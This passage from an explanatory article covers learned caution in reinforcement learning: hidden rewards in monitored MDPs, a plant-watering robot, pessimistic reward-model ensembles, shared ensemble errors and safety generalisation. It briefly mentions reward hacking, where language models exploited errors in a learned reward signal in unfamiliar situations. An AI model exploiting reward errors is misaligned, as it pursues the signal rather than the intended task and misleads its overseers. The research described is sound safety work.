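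In this grid world, taking the shortcut doesn't reduce the agent's reward when the supervisor is absent. In many real tasks, the agent receives no reward signal when the supervisor is absent, and it shouldn't treat the missing signal as a reward of zero.

### Rewards that exist but stay hidden

A *monitored Markov decision process*, or Mon-MDP, describes this situation. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) gives the example of a human supervisor who leaves the room. The agent no longer observes rewards, but its task hasn't changed, because the supervisor would give the same rewards if present.

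A Mon-MDP has two parts. The *environment* is an ordinary MDP that produces a reward at every step. The *monitor* determines whether the agent sees that reward. It has its own states and actions, such as a sensor that the agent can switch on, and it may charge for its use. At each step, the agent observes either the true environment reward or the symbol ⊥, which means "unobserved". Its goal is to maximise

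$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{t-1}\left(r^E_t + r^M_t\right)\right]$$

where $r^E_t$ is the environment reward, which counts even when hidden, and $r^M_t$ is the monitor's reward, which is negative when monitoring costs something.

Hidden rewards differ from rare ones. In a task with rare rewards, as *Beyond Optimism* (2024) explains, the agent observes every reward, although most of them are zero. It can learn from a zero that an action gained nothing, but it can't tell from ⊥ whether the action gained anything. The agent may have to do something that looks wasteful, such as walking to a button and accepting a negative reward to switch on the monitor, before it can learn the best policy.

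Sometimes no amount of exploring is enough. Two reward functions are *indistinguishable* if the agent could never tell them apart from the rewards it can observe. Mohammedalamen and Bowling use this idea to sort tasks:

- In a *solvable* task, at least one policy is optimal under every indistinguishable reward function.
- In an *unsolvable* task, no policy is, so the agent can never know whether its policy is optimal.
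- In a *hopeless* task, which is the extreme unsolvable case, every policy is optimal under some indistinguishable reward function. A task in which the agent never observes any reward is an example.

Earlier work on Mon-MDPs used small worlds where the agent could store a separate reward estimate for every state and action. Mohammedalamen and Bowling used neural networks, which can generalise from observed rewards to unobserved ones. They tested this with a simulated version of the plant-watering robot.

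### Paying to be monitored

The robot moves around a ten-by-ten room with eight plants, each fully dry, partly dry or wet. It can move in four directions, water its cell or stay where it is. It earns 1 for watering a dry or partly dry plant, which becomes one level wetter. It loses 1 for watering a wet plant and 0.2 for spilling water on the floor. Every plant starts fully dry, and at each step there is a 5% chance that one of them dries by a level. An episode lasts 100 steps. Mohammedalamen and Bowling count more than 10²¹ possible states, far too many to store in a table.

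In the first setting, the robot can ask for monitoring at any step. Asking carries a penalty of 0.2 and reveals the reward for that step. The best policy is to water the plants properly without ever asking, but the robot has to ask at first to learn that policy.

Mohammedalamen and Bowling's agent trains a reward model on the rewards it observes and uses the model's predictions to learn how to act. They compared it with an agent that counts each hidden reward as zero and an agent that discards every step with a hidden reward. The agent with the reward model soon stopped asking and came close to the best possible return. The agent that counted hidden rewards as zero kept asking continuously. It had a reason to ask when watering, because watering a dry plant seemed to earn 0.8 if it asked and zero if it didn't. The agent that discarded hidden steps asked whenever it watered, because it had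 learned only from monitored steps.

After about six million training steps, the reward-model agent's performance deteriorated and it began asking for monitoring again. Mohammedalamen and Bowling suspect *plasticity loss*, in which a network gradually loses its ability to learn, but they call the evidence preliminary.

### A half-monitored room

In the second setting, the robot has no monitoring action. It always sees its rewards in the left half of the room and never in the right half. The task is unsolvable by the definition above, because the observed rewards are equally consistent with a world where the robot should water the plants on the right and one where it shouldn't.

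The robot nevertheless watered plants properly on both sides and earned almost the same reward in each half. Mohammedalamen and Bowling measure how well the reward model generalised by dividing its average squared error where rewards are hidden by its error where they are visible:

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[(\hat R(s,a)-r)^2 \mid \text{reward hidden}\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[(\hat R(s,a)-r)^2 \mid \text{reward observed}\right]}$$

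They define *overgeneralisation* by this ratio. A value near 1 indicates good generalisation, and a value far above 1 means the model has wrongly extended familiar rewards to unfamiliar situations. In the half-monitored room, the ratio was 1.004 ± 0.013. Both errors also fell close to zero, so the ratio was not near 1 merely because the model was equally bad on both sides.

The result is consistent with the claim that the task is unsolvable, because the robot had no evidence about the right-hand side. It in effect assumed that plants that look the same should be treated the same, which was true in the room the designers built. If the plants on the right had been plastic, the robot would have received the same training data and learned the same policy, which would have been wrong. Relying on such an assumption can be reasonable, and people do it all the time, but the robot can't tell from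 its observed rewards when the assumption fails.

### Cacti that the robot never learns to avoid

The third setting puts four cacti in the unmonitored half, alongside four ordinary plants. Watering a cactus carries a penalty of 1, which the robot never sees. Cacti also look different to the robot, which sees each type of object as a pattern of three on-off values (110 for a plant and 011 for a cactus).

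The robot watered the cacti about as often as the plants, probably because the monitored half contained only plants and bare floor, which has the pattern 000. The network could predict the rewards there by distinguishing plants from floor, without learning which parts of the pattern made something a plant.

The overgeneralisation ratio was 2.05 × 10⁹, with a stated margin of ± 6.83 × 10¹³. The margin is some 33,000 times as large as the estimate, so the exact figure means very little. The ratio is so large mainly because it divides by the model's error on familiar plants, which had shrunk almost to zero. It keeps growing as the model improves on familiar plants, even if the error on cacti doesn't change. The error on cacti alone, which stayed high throughout training, is a more useful measure of the failure.

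The agent that counts hidden rewards as zero didn't water the cacti, because it had learned that watering in the unmonitored half of the room was worth nothing. It also left the ordinary plants in that half dry and spilled water on the floor, so it looks cautious only if we consider the cacti alone.

### Novel plants in a botanical garden

The fourth setting tests whether reward uncertainty can prevent such mistakes. Cacti now also grow in the monitored half, so the robot can learn to avoid them. The unmonitored half contains four plants, four cacti and four novel plants whose patterns come from the five that the robot never saw in training.

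Mohammedalamen and Bowling trained 500 reward models on the monitored half and adapted the k-of-N method to this room. In their pseudocode, the program draws ten models, averages the k lowest reward predictions, and repeats this with fresh draws. The robot then learns a policy from the average result. This method is simpler than the one in the driving test. The pseudocode includes no regret update, so the earlier optimality theorem doesn't directly apply.

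The table shows how many times per episode each agent watered each type of plant, averaged over 30 runs. The "single model" agent uses one reward model and no caution.

| Plant | Single model | 10-of-10 | 5-of-10 | 1-of-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, monitored half | 3.28 | 4.78 | 4.27 | 4.22 |
| Familiar, unmonitored half | 4.13 | 5.45 | 4.83 | 4.77 |
| Novel, 100 | 4.01 | 1.23 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
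| Novel, 111 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Novel, 010 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Novel, 001 and 101 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

When the agents watered a novel plant, it was nearly always the one with the pattern 100. Mohammedalamen and Bowling suggest that this plant looked like a "super-plant" because its pattern is the opposite of the cactus pattern, 011. The 1-of-10 agent watered it about a fifth as often as the single-model agent, but watered familiar plants 16% to 29% more often.

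Most of this improvement came from using many models, and the rest from pessimism. The risk-neutral 10-of-10 agent reduced the watering of plant 100 from 4.01 to 1.23, about 85% of the total reduction. Averaging over the models also explains why familiar plants received more water. Pessimism reduced watering for every plant type that the 10-of-10 agent gave a noticeable amount of water. Between 10-of-10 and 1-of-10, watering fell by 39% for plant 100 and by about 12% for familiar plants.

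The comparison with the single model is also uncertain. Its average of 4.01 for plant 100 has a 95% confidence interval from 0.81 to 8.02. If the true value were 0.81, the 1-of-10 agent's 0.75 would hardly be an improvement. Mohammedalamen and Bowling report the ratio between the two agents as 0.19, with an interval of only 0.19 to 0.20, which can't reflect the full uncertainty in the baseline. The effect of pessimism is better supported, since the intervals for 10-of-10 (1.10 to 1.37) and 5-of-10 (0.73 to 0.90) don't overlap. Increasing pessimism further, from 5-of-10 to 1-of-10, made little difference.

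Mohammedalamen and Bowling did not test the cautious agents in the cactus room, where the single-model robot made its worst mistake. In the garden, the robot had learned to tell plants from cacti, so its models had been trained on at least one kind of object it shouldn't water. In the cactus room, every model might treat any object that isn't floor as a plant. If so, the models would agree about the cacti, just as the image networks agreed that the letter O was a zero, and even a very pessimistic agent would water them.

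### The cost of a dry plant

Watering novel plants less is an improvement only if they don't need water. Mohammedalamen and Bowling don't specify the true reward for watering them, so the garden test, like the driving test, shows only whether the behaviour looks cautious. Plant 100 might be a cactus-like plant that rots when wet, or an ordinary plant that dies without water.

In the table, the pessimistic 1-of-10 agent watered novel plants about 0.54 fewer times per episode than the risk-neutral 10-of-10 agent, and familiar plants about 1.24 fewer times. If all of those familiar plants were dry, each missed watering would lose a reward of 1. By this rough estimate, pessimism would be worthwhile only if watering a novel plant did more than 2.3 times as much harm as watering a familiar one did good. That could be true of a rare orchid, but the penalty for watering a cactus is only 1, so the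 risk-neutral agent would earn more reward.

The garden also gives the robot few ways to be cautious. It can water a strange plant or leave it alone, but it can't ask anyone, an option it had in the room where it could give up some reward for monitoring. If the robot could give up 0.2 to see one reward in the unmonitored half, it could water one dry plant of each new type and learn whether that earned 1 or lost 1. Mohammedalamen and Bowling did not test the garden with this option.

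## When learned caution fails in new situations

Learned caution can fail in an unfamiliar situation for two reasons. First, the agent's warning signal may be wrong. If all its reward models make the same mistake, as when every network mistook the letter O for a zero, the agent detects no uncertainty and does not act cautiously. Second, an agent that learned to act safely in the tasks it practised may be unable to do so in a new one, even though it can still do the task.

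### Errors that every model shares

Disagreement within an ensemble can reveal only the mistakes that its members don't have in common. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show this with a simple model of error. They study panels of AI models that score a chatbot's answers, but the algebra applies to any ensemble of reward models. Suppose model j's prediction is wrong by $c + u_j$, where c is an error that all the models share and $u_j$ is the model's own. If these errors are independent and average zero, then for N models

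$$\mathbb{E}\left[\bar e^{\,2}\right] = \text{Var}(c) + \frac{\text{Var}(u)}{N}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[D] = \frac{N-1}{N}\,\text{Var}(u)$$

Here $\bar e$ is the error of the ensemble's average prediction, and D is the disagreement, the average squared distance of the predictions from their mean. The shared error c contributes to $\bar e$ but not to D. If the shared error is typically about 0.5 and each model's own error about 0.1, the average of twenty models will typically be wrong by about 0.5, while their predictions differ by only about 0.1.

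Planning for the lowest prediction helps a little. If the models' individual errors follow a bell curve, the lowest of twenty predictions is on average 1.87 standard deviations below the middle, or 0.19 in this example. When the shared error makes an action look 0.5 better than it is, the lowest prediction is still about 0.31 too high. Using a hundred models instead of twenty would lower it by only another 0.06.

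The agent also can't find the shared error by analysing its predictions more cleverly. Afrin and Shihab prove that any set of predictions is compatible with different true rewards, each implying a different shared error. For example, twenty networks that predict a reward of 1 for calling a round shape "0" would make the same predictions whether the true reward was 1 or 0. The agent needs outside information or an extra assumption to tell these cases apart.

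Real ensembles often share a large part of their errors. If the average correlation between two models' errors is ρ, then N models are worth about

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured an average correlation of 0.39 among nine language models used as judges, which made the panel worth 2.18 independent judges. By the formula, even an endless panel with that correlation would be worth only about 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. In about half of these cases, the judges had wrongly chosen the label "contradiction", so they were making the same mistake and not just failing on the same hard items.

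Ensembles still help to some extent. Afrin and Shihab had panels of judges choose the best of 32 candidate answers to school mathematics problems. On average, the panel of five chose a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than a single judge. Ranking answers by their lowest score from any judge, a form of pessimism, led to a correct choice 10.8% of the time, compared with 10.0% when ranking by average score. That difference is too small to distinguish from chance, but a test with 120 problems and a weak answer generator could easily fail to detect a modest benefit.

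Some forms of conservatism can backfire. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) examines language models trained to stay close to the behaviour of a reference model, which is usually assumed to make later learning safer. In unfamiliar situations where the reward signal was wrong, more conservative training led the models to exploit its errors more. This method differs from k-of-N planning, but both rely on a learned reward where the training data provide little information.

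### How training and design produce agreement

The cautious agent's digit networks differed only in their starting values and the order of their training examples. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position: Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete*, argue that such an ensemble measures only the variation that comes from the training procedure. It leaves out how the predictions would have changed with a different sample of data, as well as *bias*, error that the training method produces every time.

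One demonstration uses an artificial curve that oscillates rapidly on the left, where the data contain almost no noise, and is smooth but noisy on the right. Ten networks all smoothed over the oscillations, so their predictions on the left were clearly wrong but close to one another. They also modelled the missed oscillations as noise in the data. The ensemble therefore underestimated the uncertainty due to what it had failed to learn and overestimated the uncertainty due to noise.

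Jiménez and colleagues also trained networks on 20 fresh samples of data, with ten different starts for each, to measure the variation that a fuller estimate of uncertainty would include. Disagreement within the ten-network ensemble was smaller than this variation, even when each network was trained on a random resample of one dataset. The researchers advise users to treat such estimates as a lower bound on what a model doesn't know. The cautious agent would therefore have good reason to take care when its networks disagree, but only weak reason to relax because they agree.

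The networks' shared design can also keep them from disagreeing. Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy (2026), in *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?*, tested ensembles of *graph neural networks*, which work on connected data such as molecules and road maps. In one test, the networks were given traffic speeds at some points on a road network and predicted the speeds elsewhere, along with how uncertain each prediction was. The last column in the table shows the negative log-likelihood, which is higher when a forecast gave less probability to the actual speeds.

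| Method | Typical error in speed | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Same forecast everywhere | 16.4 | 1.37 |
| One graph network | 13.5 | 2.51 |
| Ensemble of five | 13.6 | 2.39 |
| Gaussian process | 11.1 | 0.98 |

The ensemble predicted speeds better than the constant forecast but was much worse at estimating its own uncertainty. On average, it gave the true speeds only about 36% as much probability density as the constant forecast ($e^{1.37-2.39} \approx 0.36$). Its uncertainty was low across most of the map, whereas the uncertainty of the Gaussian process, a statistical method that uses distances along the roads, grew sensibly with distance from the measured points.

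Vieira and colleagues attribute the agreement to the way graph networks smooth information. Each layer blends information about a place with information about neighbouring places, so each network's predictions change only gradually from one place to the next. All five networks fit the measured speeds, so they agree at the measured points, and the gradual change keeps them from diverging much in between. Vieira and colleagues prove an upper limit on the total disagreement. This limit is tight when the predictions are almost as smooth as they can be while still fitting the measurements, and looser when some places are poorly connected to any measured point.

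The networks made almost the same predictions with different internal weights. Averaging the weights of several networks generally gave a worse network than any one of them, which wouldn't happen if the weights were nearly identical.

This severe collapse seems to be specific to graph networks. On standard image benchmarks, an ensemble gives roughly 20% more probability to the correct answers than a single network does. In Vieira and colleagues' classification tests, the gain was under 1%, and it stayed below 3% when they changed the conditions so that errors grew. The cautious agent's digit networks don't have this smoothing, and they did disagree about clothing. But any ensemble built from copies of one design has the same limits on what it can represent as that design.

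Sharing most of a network makes this problem worse. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) avoids training many large models by attaching several small reward predictors, with only 20,480 trainable parameters in all, to one language model. The predictors' rankings of answers differed measurably, so the method produces a usable signal. However, they all use the same internal representation of the input. If the shared model represents black ice and a wet road identically, the predictors' outputs can't differ any more on the ice than on the familiar wet road.

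### Larger networks disagree less

Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, trained ensembles of ten small networks on digits and showed them clothing, using the same pictures as the cautious agent's first test. As the networks became wider, they disagreed less about both the digits and the clothing, while their accuracy on digits stayed about the same.

Kirsch suggests that a wide network already behaves like an ensemble because it averages over many internal parts. To show how averaging removes disagreement, Kirsch divided 24 networks trained on photographs into groups and compared the groups' average predictions on pictures of house numbers, which the networks had not seen in training. The averages differed less when the groups were larger. Kirsch also extracted ten different sub-networks from a single wide network and recovered much of the missing disagreement, which supports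 the explanation but doesn't prove it.

Wider networks were nevertheless slightly better at ranking clothing as less familiar than digits. Ranking only requires the networks to disagree more about clothing than about digits, and that may not be enough disagreement to make an agent cautious. In an invented example, ten narrow networks predict rewards between 0 and 0.8 for calling a boot "7", with an average of 0.3. Ten wide networks have the same average but predict between 0.28 and 0.32, while their predictions for ordinary digits differ by only 0.001. A novelty detector using the wide networks would still flag the boot, because 0.04 is much more than 0.001. But suppose an agent plans for the worst prediction and gets 0.25 for asking for help. It would ask if it used the narrow networks, but it would answer "7" if it used the wide ones, because their lowest prediction is 0.28.

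Kirsch measured disagreement about class labels, not rewards, so the size of this effect on a cautious agent is unknown. Still, the result suggests that tests with tiny networks could overstate how cautious the same method would be with large ones.

### What an outside check can establish

The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) calls ensembles the de facto standard because they have consistently outperformed approximate Bayesian methods on accuracy, calibration and the detection of unfamiliar inputs. Their advantage narrows once engineers calibrate the individual networks properly. Even if ensembles are the best method available, they can still miss a critical hazard.

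An ensemble does not compare new inputs with its training data. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026) points out, in discussing engineering simulations, that how useful an ensemble is on unfamiliar inputs depends on whether its members happen to respond differently to them, and that engineers have to check this by experiment. For the car, engineers could leave one known hazard, such as gravel, out of training and then test whether the reward models disagree about it. Since the engineers know the true reward for driving on gravel, they could also check whether the models are wrong. But disagreement about gravel is only weak evidence that the models would also disagree about black ice.

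Even checking for one sort of input can take a lot of data. Afrin and Shihab derived a guarantee that uses outside quality scores to limit how far a panel's errors can mislead it. With 80 pairs of answers, the allowance for sampling error was about 0.61, while their estimate of the panel's error variance was about 0.017, so the guarantee was valid but too imprecise to be useful. They calculate that a precise one would need about 100,000 pairs.

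### An audit of learned risk in Atari games

Some agents get a different warning signal from *distributional reinforcement learning*, in which they learn the probability distribution of each action's returns instead of just the average. Designers can then use CVaR to have the agent choose the action with the best average return in, say, the worst tenth of cases.

In *When Can Learned Uncertainty Be Trusted?*, Prasad (2026) checked whether these learned ranges match the true range of returns in miniature versions of the Atari games Breakout, Seaquest and Asterix. The simulator allowed Prasad to save the game at a chosen moment, force the agent to take one of its two preferred actions, and then let it play on. Repeating this 2,000 times for each action gave a close estimate of the true range.

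The audit focused on moments when the agent's learned ranges implied a trade-off between two actions. Suppose one action always earns 5, while another earns 0 or 10 with equal probability. Both average 5, but a careful agent would choose the first and a gambler might choose the second. Prasad scored each moment by how far the two ranges differed beyond the difference in their averages. The score is zero when one action is at least as good as the other at every level of luck.

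The table covers the moments in the highest-scoring 2% where the simulations could establish which action was safer, judged by the worst tenth of outcomes. It shows how often each way of choosing picked the safer action, and the average loss in CVaR compared with always choosing correctly.

| Game | Safer pick, using learned risk | Safer pick, ignoring risk | Loss, using learned risk | Loss, ignoring risk |
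|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 81% | 44% | 0.20 | 1.36 |
| Seaquest | 34% | 63% | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Asterix | 52% | 48% | 0.20 | 0.26 |

The learned ranges were useful in Breakout, no better than chance in Asterix, and worse than chance in Seaquest. When Prasad looked at the worst quarter of outcomes in Seaquest instead of the worst tenth, the share of safer picks fell to 24%. Each figure comes from only 27 to 35 moments, but the Seaquest result is unlikely to be due to chance. Two other algorithms of the same family also gave mixed results, and Prasad found no signal that a user could check in advance to decide whether to trust the learned risk.

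The simulations refuted 66% to 84% of the trade-offs that looked largest, depending on the game, and confirmed none of the trade-offs in the 735 moments audited for the main algorithm. Some of the clearest errors came from Breakout after the agent had already lost the ball. All 2,000 simulated futures then gave the same return, but the agent's learned ranges still implied a choice between risks. Since the audit confirmed no trade-offs, the "safer" action in the table may often have simply been the better one, which makes the Breakout success weaker evidence that the agent had learned about risk.

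The audit can detect real risk. Prasad built a corridor where one action always gives a reward of 0.5 and the other gives 0.5 plus or minus an amount shown on the screen. There, the audit confirmed 97% of the trade-offs, and the learned ranges identified the safer action at least 99% of the time. So the algorithm can learn about risk when the risk is prominent and simple, but it failed to do so reliably in the games.

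These results don't give an error rate for the cautious agent. Prasad tested the distributional agents' estimates of chance at moments from their ordinary play, while the cautious agent relies on disagreement among its networks about rewards in situations it has never met. The distributional agents also learn partly from their own changing predictions of future returns, which Prasad suspects creates the false risks. The cautious agent's networks learn directly from observed rewards instead.

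Sorting moments by apparent risk brings the largest overestimates to the top. A 1-of-20 agent has a similar problem because it acts on the lowest of twenty valuations, which may be low because of a real hazard or because one network is badly wrong. Averaging five networks reduced Prasad's false trade-offs from 95% to 57% in Asterix, but only from 100% to 98% in Seaquest. The corrected ranges still had almost no correlation with the true risks.

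Prasad's method would be just as useful for learned caution. Researchers could find the states where a cautious agent and a risk-neutral one choose differently, then measure which choice earns more reward. In the driving test, they would first have to define a hidden penalty for hitting obstacles on the road.

### Safe behaviour that doesn't transfer to new tasks

An agent with a perfect warning signal still has to work out how to behave carefully. Suppose a drone learns to deliver parcels by copying a pilot. If the destination moves by two metres, the direct route hardly changes. But if a tower is in the way, those two metres may decide whether the safe route passes left or right of the tower. A drone that has seen a few routes could guess the new direct route fairly well but the new safe route badly.

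*Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (Slutzky, Slor and colleagues, 2026) argues that this difference is partly inherent in safety and not just a result of poor training. The paper compares learners that imitate a safe teacher with learners that imitate a teacher that ignores safety. It measures *imitation error*, the distance between what the learner does and what the teacher would do, on familiar and new tasks.

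The theory concerns *linear control*, the standard mathematics for keeping a system such as a ship or a chemical plant near a desired state. The task specifies the relative importance of different deviations, such as drifting off course and losing speed. The ordinary controller, $K_{\text{unsafe}}$, does best when disturbances are random and average zero. The safe controller, $K_{\text{safe}}$, does best against the most harmful disturbances of a limited total size.

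Slutzky and colleagues compare the two by their *Lipschitz constants*, written Lip. This is the largest factor by which a change in the task can change the right controller. Under certain conditions, they prove that

$$\text{Lip}(K_{\text{safe}}) \;\ge\; \frac{\alpha^3}{\|A\|\left(2 + 4\|B\|^2\|R^{-1}\|\right)}\;\text{Lip}(K_{\text{unsafe}})$$

‖A‖ is the largest share of a deviation that can remain after one step without control. ‖B‖ measures how strongly actions affect the system, and ‖R⁻¹‖ is large when some action has a small penalty. The number α lies between 0 and 1 and is highest when the deviations that fade most slowly are also the easiest to correct and their correction has the smallest penalty.

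With α, ‖B‖ and ‖R⁻¹‖ all equal to 1, the factor is 1/(6‖A‖). If 1% of a deviation remains after each step, the safe controller is at least about 17 times as sensitive to the task as the ordinary one. If 20% remains, the factor is about 0.8, so the theorem doesn't establish that the safe controller is more sensitive. The guaranteed gap is largest in systems that settle almost by themselves, where the ordinary controller makes only small corrections and hardly depends on the task, so the theorem is less alarming than the phrase "arbitrarily greater" might suggest. But in numerical tests, the safe controller was consistently more sensitive, even in systems that didn't meet the theorem's conditions.

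A higher Lipschitz constant usually makes a relationship harder to learn from examples, but the theorem doesn't directly measure learning. Slutzky and colleagues measured it in three sets of experiments. The table gives the average imitation errors, in units that differ between settings.

| Setting | Teacher | Error on training tasks | Error on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear control | Ignores safety | 1.36 | 33.76 |
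| Linear control | Safe | 2.16 | 4,018.10 |
| Quadcopter | Ignores safety | 0.33 | 24.81 |
| Quadcopter | Avoids banned regions | 0.61 | 144.69 |
| Quadcopter | Withstands pushes | 0.71 | 194.16 |
| Customer management | Ignores safety | 15.77 | 16.93 |
| Customer management | Safe | 16.48 | 25.94 |

The linear-control learners in the table trained on a limited number of examples. Slutzky and colleagues also tried learners that matched their teachers perfectly on every training task. On new tasks, these learners' error was still 1,265.53 with the safe teacher and 14.16 with the other teacher, so imperfect learning of the training tasks can't explain the gap.

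In the second experiment, a small neural network controlled the four rotors of a simulated quadcopter, and each task was a different target position. One safe teacher steered around a fixed set of randomly placed cubes. The other had learned to cope with an outside force that pushed the quadcopter in the most harmful direction. On new targets, imitators of the safe teachers had errors about six and eight times as large as those of imitators of the teacher that ignored safety. Their errors on training targets were small but also about twice as large, so the safe teachers were somewhat harder to copy even on those targets.

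In the customer-management experiment, a version of Llama 3.2 with about one billion parameters learned to operate a simulated web browser by imitating OpenAI's GPT-5.2. A typical task was to create an account with a given name and email address. GPT-5.2 worked either with safety instructions or without them. With the instructions, for example, it notified users before saving personal information and warned them about invalid email addresses. On new kinds of task, Llama's error rose by about 57% when it had learned from the teacher with safety instructions, and by 7% when it had learned from the one without. Llama is far smaller here than today's leading models, so the experiment can't show how large the gap would be for them.

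Imitation error is an imperfect measure of danger. A quadcopter that passes a cube on the opposite side from its teacher has a large error but no accident, while a slight deviation near the edge of a cube could cause a collision. The 119-fold difference in linear-control error on new tasks therefore doesn't mean 119 times as many accidents. The experiments do show that a learner can copy a safe teacher well on the training tasks and still depart from it badly on a new one.

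### Whether planning offers a way out

The cautious agent predicts rewards and plans its behaviour from those predictions, rather than copying a teacher. Slutzky and colleagues limit their claim to imitation and suggest looking for representations of tasks and safety that simplify the relationship between them. A reward function might be one. A penalty of 100 for hitting the tower applies wherever the parcel is going, and a planner can use it to find a new route for each destination.

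Planning also makes abrupt changes in the safe route less dangerous. Suppose an agent's predicted rewards are never wrong by more than ε. If returns are scaled as averages, as Mohammedalamen and colleagues scale them, the predicted return of every policy is also within ε of its true return, so the policy that looks best earns at most 2ε less than the best policy. A small error may send the drone round the wrong side of the tower, but only when both sides are almost equally good. An imitator has no such protection, and may fly into the tower if it averages a route to the left with a route to the right.

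Planning, unlike imitation, can avoid the problem that Slutzky and colleagues describe, but only if the predicted rewards are accurate or the ensemble detects that they aren't. If a drone's reward models all treat a glass wall as open air, its planner will choose routes that pass through the glass.

Planning also requires a usable model of the world. A real quadcopter would have to cope with gusts and worn rotors, as Slutzky and colleagues' second quadcopter teacher coped with pushes, but the k-of-N agent doesn't account for that kind of uncertainty. Planning from scratch may also be too slow in a complicated world. Engineers might then train a fast network to copy the planner's choices, but that network would be imitating a safe teacher, so the transfer problem could return.

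Existing tests of learned caution don't show how well it would transfer. Mohammedalamen and colleagues change what the agent sees but keep the task the same, and they train a new ensemble whenever they change the rewards. A suitable test would train one ensemble on obstacles during deliveries to several destinations, then give the agent a new destination and a new kind of obstacle. Researchers could compare this agent with one trained to imitate a safe pilot, and count collisions and completed deliveries instead of measuring the distance from a teacher. They should also vary the destination and the obstacle separately, because a crash at a new destination might come from a bad plan, while a crash into a newobstacle might happen because the reward models all predicted it was harmless.

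## What theory proves about abstaining and asking for help

An agent whose reward models all wrongly predict that an obstacle is harmless could learn the truth by hitting it, but if the crash is fatal, the agent cannot use what it learned. Several theorists have studied what an agent can guarantee when some mistakes are *catastrophes*, meaning errors that no later good behaviour can make up for. In general it can guarantee nothing, so every positive result depends on an extra assumption about how the agent can recognise or avoid dangerous actions without trying them.

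### The "Heaven or Hell" problem

Suppose an agent must choose between two actions it has never tried. One leads permanently to a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step, and the other leads permanently to a state that gives 0. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. The agent has no information that distinguishes the two actions, so any rule that picks the right one would pick the wrong one if the two were swapped. Experimenting doesn't help, because the agent can't undo its first choice. It can do no better than guess, and over T steps a guess yields about T/2 less reward on average than the right choice. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) describes a harsher version, in which one action is unboundedly good and the other unboundedly bad.

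Most learning theory avoids the problem by assuming that the agent can recover from any error. For example, the agent may return to the start after each episode, or be able to reach any state from any other. Under these assumptions, the agent can safely try everything.

Another way to avoid the problem is to compare the agent only with the best it could still do from its current state. By that standard, an agent in Hell performs perfectly, because every action there is equally bad. Plaut and colleagues instead compare the agent's total reward with that of a mentor who starts in the same state and makes their own choices. If the mentor goes to Heaven and the agent goes to Hell, the agent's regret is T − 1.

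### Acting alone, with the option to abstain

Liaw and Plaut's agent cannot ask for help, but it can always decline to act. In each of T rounds, it sees an input x and either *abstains*, which always earns 0, or *commits*, which means following a policy it learned earlier. Committing earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. A car is in roughly the same position, since it gains a little from each safe journey and can lose far more in a crash.

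Each input is a list of n numbers, and its distance from the origin, ‖x‖, measures how unfamiliar it is. At the origin, committing earns a positive reward. The smoothness assumption is that the rewards for committing on two inputs differ by at most L times the distance between them, so committing can only gradually turn from good to bad. When the agent abstains, it doesn't learn what committing would have earned.

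If r(x) is the reward for committing on x, and $y_t$ is 1 when the agent commits in round t and 0 when it abstains, its regret is

$$\text{Reg}(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[\max(0,\, r(x_t)) - y_t\, r(x_t)\right]$$

The agent succeeds if its expected regret grows more slowly than T, so that the average per round shrinks to zero.

Many standard algorithms begin by trying every action once. Liaw and Plaut show in a few lines why this can be disastrous. Let r(x) = 1 − L‖x‖, so that committing becomes steadily worse as inputs become less familiar. An agent that commits in the first round does worse than one that abstains by at least L‖x₁‖ − 1, and therefore

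$$\mathbb{E}[\text{Reg}(T)] \;\ge\; L\,\mathbb{E}\|x_1\| - 1$$

If the average distance of an input is infinite, so is the expected regret. The average is infinite when very unfamiliar inputs are fairly common, for example when the chance of an input lying beyond distance R falls only in proportion to 1/R. The theorem requires such a distribution. If the average distance is finite, the expected loss from the first try is also finite, although it may still be unacceptable.

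Caution has limits as well. Suppose that every input lies at distance T from the origin, and that a fair coin decides between two worlds. In the good world, committing always earns 1. In the bad world, it earns 1 − LT. The agent can't tell the worlds apart until it commits, so consider what each choice loses:

- If it ever commits, there is a one-in-two chance that it is in the bad world, where the first commitment loses LT − 1.
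- If it never commits, there is a one-in-two chance that it is in the good world, where it misses a reward of 1 in each of T rounds.

Its expected regret is therefore at least the smaller of (LT − 1)/2 and T/2. Both grow in proportion to T, so no algorithm succeeds in both worlds. With L = 1 and 1,000 rounds, one mistake loses 999 and permanent caution loses up to 1,000. The argument requires the inputs to be further away the longer the agent runs. If their distribution stays fixed, a long enough run gives the agent time to learn.

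### An agent that learns where to abstain

Liaw and Plaut's algorithm draws a boundary around the familiar inputs, at distance ln T from the origin. Outside it, the agent always abstains. Inside, it divides the space into small cubes with sides of length $w = T^{-1/(n+2)}$ and keeps the average reward it has earned in each. It stops committing in a cube for good once

$$\hat\mu + \gamma + L\sqrt{n}\,w < 0$$

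Here $\hat\mu$ is the average reward so far, γ is an allowance for chance that shrinks as the agent makes more tries, and $L\sqrt{n}\,w$ is the most the reward can vary within the cube. The agent gives up on a cube only when even a generous estimate of its value is negative.

So this agent is cautious only beyond the boundary. Inside it, the agent commits in every new cube and learns from any losses. For a million rounds with L = 1, the boundary is at 13.8, so one commitment can lose at most about 14 times the largest possible gain. The agent can tolerate losses of that size because it needs few tries to identify a very bad cube. If one cube is twice as harmful as another, it takes roughly a quarter as many tries to rule out.

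With noise of variance σ² in the rewards, the guarantee is

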